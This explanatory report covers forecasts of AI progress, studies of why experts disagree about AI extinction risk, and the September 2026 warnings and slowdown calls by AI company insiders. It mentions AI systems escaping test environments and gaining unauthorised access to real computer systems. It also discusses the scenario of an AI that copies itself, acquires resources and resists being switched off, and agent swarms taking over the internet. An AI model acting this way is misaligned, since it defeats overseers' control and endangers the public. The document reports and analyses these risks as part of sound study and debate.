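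Kokotajlo reviewed the rest of his predictions in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted that in 2025 developers would stop competing mainly on size and let models work longer before answering, which is roughly what reasoning models do. He also predicted AI agents in 2025, useful AI assistants in 2026 and no jump in economic growth from AI by then. He expected hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots regularly, and the actual number is higher.

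Kokotajlo's clearest mistake was his prediction about propaganda. In his story, AI-written persuasion and censorship split the internet until American liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He told Collier that he was "probably just wrong" about this, though nobody has good data on how much AI has influenced politics. He also wrongly predicted that developers would train assistants on video games and that new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024, a year when it got worse.

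Kokotajlo's forecasting record is impressive, but it is hard to say how much of it was skill. He says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years, and people might not be discussing his scenario now if it had gone badly. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021 that turned out more accurate. Few people wrote such detailed stories, so there is little to compare his with.

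Kokotajlo's success with his 2021 story doesn't carry over fully to *AI 2027*. He thinks the second forecast was easier because it looked fewer years ahead, but harder because it included more technological changes. The 2021 story covered AI's move from predicting text to acting as an agent. *AI 2027* adds new kinds of learning, new designs and an intelligence explosion, which nobody has a track record of predicting.

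### From test scores to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that forecasters in the AI Digest survey were about right on test scores and gave a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It says this "naively" suggests that HLMI is on track for 2030.

But Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the 2025 results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be chance. Forecasters who expect the same scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. According to Epoch AI, Lifland's and Erdil's timelines differ largely because Erdil thinks test results are a poorer guide to general ability than Lifland does. An accurate forecast of FrontierMath scores is not evidence for either view.

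Test tasks are also not typical of real work. Epoch AI describes the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, as clean, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel. Real AI research may involve millions of lines of code and many experiments at once, so a model could pass the test without being able to take over a researcher's job.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how much a forecast's outcome depends on the task chosen. In January, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing five harder ones. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected. AI had solved the hardest Olympiad problem and finished a Pokémon game, and its mathematical results were good enough for a top journal, though it might not have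 explained them well enough to publish. But it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, which requires months of dealing with caterers, photographers and relatives. Cotra noted that tasks that are easy to specify, and so easy to forecast, also tend to be easier for AI.

Cotra therefore did not think early milestones should automatically raise the chance of an intelligence explosion. Suppose someone expects AGI in 2050, 24 years from now, purely because they think AI will improve slowly. If AI improves 1.4 times as fast as they assumed, the wait shrinks to about 17 years, which moves the date to 2043. But if they chose 2050 because they doubt AI will learn to handle weddings, faster progress in mathematics gives them much less reason to change that date.

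Revenue is better evidence than test scores in one respect, because customers pay only for what they find useful. Epoch AI quotes Patel as saying that models are getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue exceeded both groups' expectations. But a company can earn a lot from programmers alone, so high revenue doesn't show that AI is close to doing everything.

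Christiano worked out in advance how much one result should change his mind. In early 2022, he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, gave it at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, in line with Yudkowsky's estimate for the medal being at least twice his own.

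## Studies of why informed people disagree

Christiano decided in advance how much one Olympiad result should change his view. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to do something similar on whether AI will destroy humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer.

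### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven of the study's 22 participants had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the institute's 2022 tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters. "Risk sceptics" is a better name for this group than "sceptics", because they doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, not that it would surpass people. The other 11, the "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested many of the concerned participants.

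The participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median risk sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. For the project, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Risk sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
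| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their forecasts, but argument had little to do with it. Three of the six cited growing attention from governments and the public.

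This kind of stubbornness is common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run studies together, but nobody can test forecasts for 2100 by experiment.

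The two groups were much closer on the chance that the next thousand years would bring severe harm, which included extinction, a halved population or very low well-being. They differed on when it would come. The concerned group gave it a 35% chance before 2100 and a 1% chance from 2200 to 3023, while the risk sceptics gave it 7.6% and 20%.

### Which observations would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median risk sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

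Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with one typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found these abilities, Yael would move to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If testers found nothing, Yael would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Weighted by how likely the pair thought each result was, the expected gap is about 21.5 points. The best crux would therefore close only about 5% of their disagreement, and only because the tests would probably find nothing.

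Arithmetic explains part of this. A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing new evidence. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises their estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Progress in AI's abilities would also have little effect on either group's estimate of the risk. One question was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, which the proofs of 2026 have presumably settled. The risk sceptics had given AI a 20% chance of doing so and the concerned 10%. The concerned expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. The risk sceptics expected to put it at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The median person in either group would not change their estimate if US economic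 growth averaged 4% a year until 2030.

Each group cared most about whether people like themselves changed their minds. If the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, the risk sceptics' median estimate would rise to 1%. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median risk sceptic's would not change.

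These answers are shaky, because people may not know what would persuade them. The concerned often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them became less worried during the study because of the political response to AI. They also twice estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if there were two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Their median estimate was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour.

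### Arguments taken apart premise by premise

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare people who had never debated each other, which avoids the time and expense of bringing opponents together for two months. The researchers extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast is a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives.

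Two models independently broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third compared the results and made the final choice. The models sorted the premises into five types:

- **Fact:** countermeasures have followed earlier technological breakthroughs.
- **Forecast:** superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- **Cause and effect:** a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages, as a spam filter does.
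- **Definition:** controlling superintelligence for ever amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine".
- **Value:** contact with real people is better than contact with AI.

The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and searched for premises that could not both be true. They labeled a disagreement a root if settling any other disagreement would still leave it unresolved.

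LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, disagreed on seven points, three of which underlay the rest. These were whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable.

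The table compares how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was the root of a disagreement. Definitions make up the rest.

| Type | Extinction: premises | Extinction: roots | Jobs: premises | Jobs: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
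| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Cause and effect was the largest source of disagreement about existential risk, and forecasts were the largest source of disagreement about jobs. Guests cited many facts but seldom disagreed about them. Arguments about AI and human relationships were the only ones in which values and definitions caused more disagreement than their share of premises would predict, and the sample was small enough for this to be chance.

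The labels are too uncertain to justify the precision of the reported decimals. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models had to infer at least one premise that the guest never stated. The boundaries between types are also unclear. For example, LeCun said that superintelligence will not be a single sudden event, and the models labelled this a fact, though it is plainly about the future. Relabelling such cases would probably strengthen the finding that people rarely disagree about present facts, but it could change the balance between forecasts and causes.

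Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. However, models had written the summaries, and the students had already reviewed arguments from the same 30 summaries in an earlier round, after which the system changed. They did not check the later step of classifying disagreements. The guests, who all accepted invitations to a technology podcast, are also a narrow group and may share more values than the public does.

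The five types also lack a category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Koçak and colleagues classed these as disagreements about values and acknowledge the limitation. In the adversarial collaboration, views on evidence were one of the main differences between the two groups. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the risk sceptics wanted real demonstrations and distrusted long chains of reasoning about the future.

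### If AI matched the best researchers by 2027

In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and what would follow if it did.

The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. For example, a model trained with twice the computing power, using methods that need only half as much for the same performance, counts as a fourfold increase. The median expert gave a 20% chance that progress would become three times as fast, with effective compute growing as much in two years as it had in the six years to the start of 2024. The median superforecaster gave an 8% chance.

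Participants then assumed that by 2027 AI would do better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, which closed most of the gap. Nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. Oddly, the experts' median hardly changed, but with only eight experts, the median can stay the same even when several change their answers. Success on day-long research tasks would have given both groups little new information, because many participants already expected it.

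Experts and superforecasters disagreed about the effects of AI progress even when they agreed about its speed. The survey covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume that progress accelerated threefold or tenfold, but the gap remained. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

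The exact medians mean little because the study had 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR treats the results as only suggestive.

### Where two people with the same forecast part

Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, both give a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. They can still give very different probabilities of human extinction. Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

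| Step | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds people in nearly all such work by 2100 | 90% | 90% |
| It then far surpasses them in everything and gains real power before 2100 | 80% | 30% |
| It pursues goals that kill most people, and nobody stops it | 50% | 5% |
| The catastrophe is permanent | 60% | 10% |
| All four | 22% | 0.14% |

The totals are close to the final medians in the adversarial collaboration. The first row also comes from that study, and the last row follows roughly from its forecasts for mass death and existential catastrophe. The two middle rows are guesses chosen to make the totals fit.

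Ruth and Omar first disagree at the second step. Omar expects a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use the most powerful systems widely. They disagree most about the third step, where their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Omar thinks that few of the goals an AI might have would require killing anyone. Ruth replies that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and that people would be in the way. On the last step, Omar points out that it would be hard to reach everyone in remote places.

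If Omar accepted Ruth's 50% at the third step, his total would rise only to 1.35%, still a sixteenth of hers. Because their disagreement is spread over several steps, one discovery is unlikely to resolve it.

They may also disagree about whether extinction requires every safeguard to fail or only one. Suppose humanity has five safeguards, each with an independent 20% chance of failing. If extinction requires all five to fail, its chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If any single failure is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Two people could therefore agree on every safeguard's chance of failing and still give very different estimates of the risk of extinction. One of the concerned, under the alias Teshi, described the two camps similarly, saying that risk sceptics ask what must go wrong for people to die out, while the concerned ask what must go right for them to survive.

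### Which explanations have evidence behind them

The adversarial collaboration is fairly good evidence that simple misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. Participants spent dozens of hours on the subject, and each side could list most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the risk sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the one that group had put first, that survival requires many things to go right.

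Differing starting odds are a better-supported explanation. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that people cannot disagree if they are rational, start with the same probabilities, and all know one another's current probabilities and rationality. Lasting disagreement therefore means that at least one of these conditions fails. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The risk sceptics thought it was the claim that humans would go extinct after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

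This still doesn't explain where the starting odds come from. A preference for theory over precedent might cause them, but another reader suggested that it could result from them. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to history. Asking the same people about a subject other than AI would help distinguish between these explanations.

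People may also differ in how they express what they don't know as a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, so two people with identical information could reasonably give different answers. But those answers would differ by at most a factor of four, while the two groups' median risk estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

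The evidence on professional identity is mixed. Each group trusted its own kind of expert. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning participants respected would suggest that there was new evidence, rather than because participants wanted to conform. The study recruited mostly superforecasters on one side and AI specialists on the other, so profession is hard to separate from opinion. In the larger LEAP panel, experts from different professions gave similar forecasts.

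There is only indirect evidence that financial interest explains the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic about AI. Money could explain this, but so could worried people avoiding industry jobs. Financial interest is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, since they presumably had little to gain from them. Not all motives are financial. One reader argued that people worried about AI have a personal stake in being right, because they would then be among the most important people in history.

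Personality is the least tested explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the risk sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, which might mean they were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Both ideas are based on impressions of 22 participants.

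## The warnings of September 2026 and public fear

The argument about extinction reached a much larger audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Within a week, several colleagues had agreed with him and the heads of rival AI companies had called for slower progress. Polls over the following month found widespread worry about AI among Americans, though much of that worry may have had little to do with superintelligence.

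### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and said he was leaving the industry.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than most headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, not fake. Researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon accused Anthropic of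 racing because it believed it was the only responsible company. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that competition would push it to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered the risks from current systems low. His estimate was therefore about AI that nobody has built yet. It was high for the field, since the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey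 gave 5% to extinction or a similar disaster, with no ten-year limit.

Other insiders agreed with Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, as saying that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who no longer works at an AI company, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

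The highest figure came in October from Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and called for a pause. He meant the number as a rough expression of his view that the basic questions about AI safety are still open and will stay open until it is too late to change course.

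Politicians also responded quickly. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. President Trump disagreed and blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, *The Times of Israel* reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

### How company leaders came to support a slowdown

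During the summer, before Coxon resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their tests, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). A few days before Coxon's post, OpenAI head Sam Altman and others at the company also warned that AI was entering a frightening phase.

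On September 12, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough and that AI's abilities had to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, soon agreed. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in the space of nine hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports the essay's forecast that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

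Amodei's plan began with outside evaluators who would have offices, badges and laptops inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Next, companies and democratic governments would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes what Amodei hoped to negotiate with China and other authoritarian governments, from the easiest agreement to the hardest:

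- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Altman said that even with a slowdown, progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could have been. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed any coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

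Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than its content. The essay appeared four days after the resignation, but Amodei had already signed a call in July for the means to slow AI down.

### What three organised responses asked for or did

That July statement was one of three organised responses, which people often lump together as calls to stop AI. They differ a great deal.

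| Response | Who | What it asked for or did | A slowdown at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, public figures and members of the public | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | Only of work on superintelligence |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to create ways of slowing automated AI research | No |
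| Training delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model postponed by at least six weeks | Yes, at one company |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, organised the first statement. Its signatories wanted the ban to remain until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The ban would not cover other AI. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible could sign the statement without contradiction, so a signature is not evidence that the signer expects superintelligence soon.

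*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they have no good way to coordinate. The employees therefore asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let all the leading developers slow down together. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. This may explain how Meta's chief AI scientist could sign the statement two months before Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown.

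The number of signatures does not show how common the view is among employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. Junior employees who did not sign may have disagreed or never received an invitation.

Of the three, only Anthropic's delay changed what a company did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined possible legislation and described steps that Anthropic was already taking. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails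 in new essay* that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new leading model for research into more capable ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Both judgements can be right because a six-week delay could lose Anthropic customers and a lead over its rivals, while its researchers would keep improving their methods and still make much of the progress.

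Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He wants the companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argues that Anthropic is giving up more than the delay suggests, since it is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

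### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. On this view, the warnings raise the companies' valuations and encourage regulation that large firms can afford more easily than small ones. The timing gave the critics some support, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

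Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". By resigning when he did, he gave up Anthropic shares that he would have started to receive two months later. He still owns OpenAI shares, but someone trying to raise their price would be unlikely to accuse OpenAI of endangering everyone. His proposals would not suit either company. According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he thinks preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities.

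The charge is more plausible against company leaders, who asked for rules that their companies could probably live with, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI put off its plans to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, and Amodei was worrying about AI's dangers in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. A warning can also be both sincere and useful to the person who gives it. Evidence that Amodei is sincere, or that his company profits, would not show whether his warnings are correct.

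Axios argues that outsiders should take insiders' warnings seriously because insiders see unreleased models, but admits that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings. Inside knowledge is a good reason to believe a report about what a model can do today, but a weaker reason to believe a forecast of extinction, which depends on how future systems will behave and how governments will respond.

The computer scientist Cal Newport objects on different grounds in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He accepts that the insiders believe what they say and blames an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he is as angry at the companies as many believers in superintelligence are. He thinks the real danger comes from agents that have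 hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

The technology critic Paris Marx sees the apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI products and draws attention away from more ordinary harms (described in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

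Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

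This is good evidence against the simplest version of Marx's argument, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among different subjects. It is less relevant to institutions. A newspaper has only one front page, and a legislature can debate only so many bills, so months of attention to extinction could still displace other subjects even if no reader became less concerned about them. A few headlines in an experiment also influence people much less than a week of constant coverage.

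### Why this warning spread

Coxon's argument was not new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), by Fortune's business editor, compares the response to Coxon's post with the responses to earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. These figures are total views, so a person who saw a post five times may be counted five times.

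Lichtenberg's first explanation is that the public had already turned against the industry, largely over data centres. In several trackers, opposition to data centres reached a majority in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Someone who already resents AI companies may be more willing to believe they are reckless.

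The second explanation is a cascade, in which a belief spreads because other people seem to hold it. Suppose each person has a private hint about whether AI is dangerous, and each hint is right two times out of three. The first two people say it is dangerous. The third has a hint that it is safe, but two hints outweigh one, so she also says it is dangerous. A fourth person now hears three warnings, but only the first two contain any information, and the warnings that follow add no more.

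A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right. The replies from Hubinger and Marks are better evidence than a large number of reposts, because both know the work firsthand. But they count for less than two independent opinions would, since both work at the same company and have probably heard the same arguments.

### What the polls asked

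A CBS News poll published on September 18, ten days after Coxon resigned, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs, and overall, pessimism outweighed optimism.

A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on October 8, asked US adults about the speed of AI's development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the results:

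| AI is developing... | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Too fast | 64% |
| About right | 27% |
| Too slow | 8% |

About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans, and people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

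It is easy to read too much into these answers. A person can say AI is moving "too fast" because of electricity bills or school essays. Wanting AI under human control is also different from wanting it to slow down. If 80% want control and 64% say "too fast", at least 16% want control but don't say AI is moving too fast.

One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, but said he didn't know how things would turn out. A pollster would correctly record him as worried about AI, though superintelligence was not his main worry.

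### Expecting superintelligence and fearing it

The evidence is mixed on whether people who expect more from AI fear it more. Marks says that concern grows with seniority inside AI companies, where people presumably expect the most. In the LEAP panel, however, the public expected the least from AI and was the least positive about its effects. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner, but fewer of them thought a very bad outcome fairly likely.

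Changes over time also suggest that people's expectations of AI don't explain the public mood well. Between the first LEAP wave in 2025 and the spring of 2026, the public's average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 barely rose, while opposition to data centres became a majority view. People seem to have turned against the industry without coming to think its technology much more powerful. But the two results come from different samples, and people can oppose data centres without fearing AI.

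All of this evidence is correlational. Senior staff differ from junior staff in age, wealth and responsibility as well as in what they expect, and Democrats may distrust AI partly because they distrust a president who promotes it. The experiment by Hoes and Gilardi does show causation, but it tested the effect of reading about catastrophe, which did not separate the expectation that AI will become superintelligent from the suggestion that it will do harm. A better test would be to persuade some participants that superintelligence is near, without saying whether it would be good or bad, and then measure how afraid they are.

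### From belief to action

The people in this episode differed widely in whether they believed a catastrophe was possible, felt afraid, wanted a slowdown or acted on any of these, and having one of these responses did not necessarily mean having the others.

| Person | View of the danger | What they want | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI could kill everyone this decade | Perhaps a temporary ban on improving AI | Resigned and gave up his shares |
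| Hubinger | Over 10% chance of extinction within a decade | A way to align superintelligence | Stayed at Anthropic |
| Amodei | Good choices can make the risks very small | A slower pace, but no pause | Delayed training by six weeks |
| Newport | Serious harm, but no superintelligence from present agents | An end to work on the riskiest agents | Supported a boycott |
| Theusch | Unsure | To keep his job | Felt that he could do nothing |

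Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but disagreed about where to work, and their choices don't show which of them is more frightened. Hubinger's decision to stay makes sense if he thinks he can reduce the risk from inside, and Coxon's decision to leave makes sense if he thinks that everyone who stays helps keep the race going.

Many outsiders judge the warnings by how the people who give them behave. Wennerberg argues that safety researchers fail to persuade because they discuss the end of the world so calmly. He writes that most people who believed there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year would be distraught, whereas these researchers make charts. Few people doubt the sincerity of the Stop AI protesters who chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. But calm is a poor test of belief, since people who defuse bombs for a living stay calm while believing the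 bombs are real.

The public's behaviour is harder to assess because the polls mostly recorded attitudes. At the end of 2025, only about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem, so worry about AI was widespread but few people ranked it first. Coxon's post may have raised that figure, but viewing a post on X takes a second and commits nobody to anything. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave readers anxious and unsure what to do next. Theusch would probably agree, having said of AI, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it." People who feel that way may carry on as before, however frightened they are.

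## The expectation that AI will solve the world's problems

Dario Amodei, who called for slower AI progress in September 2026, had earlier made one of the most detailed cases for welcoming powerful AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he tried to guess what such AI could achieve within five to ten years of its arrival if everything goes right. His guesses included cures for most diseases and rapid growth in poor countries.

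### From intelligence to cures

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks and can direct laboratory experiments. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He argued that it would not transform the world within days, because experiments take time, but that it could still achieve much despite such obstacles.

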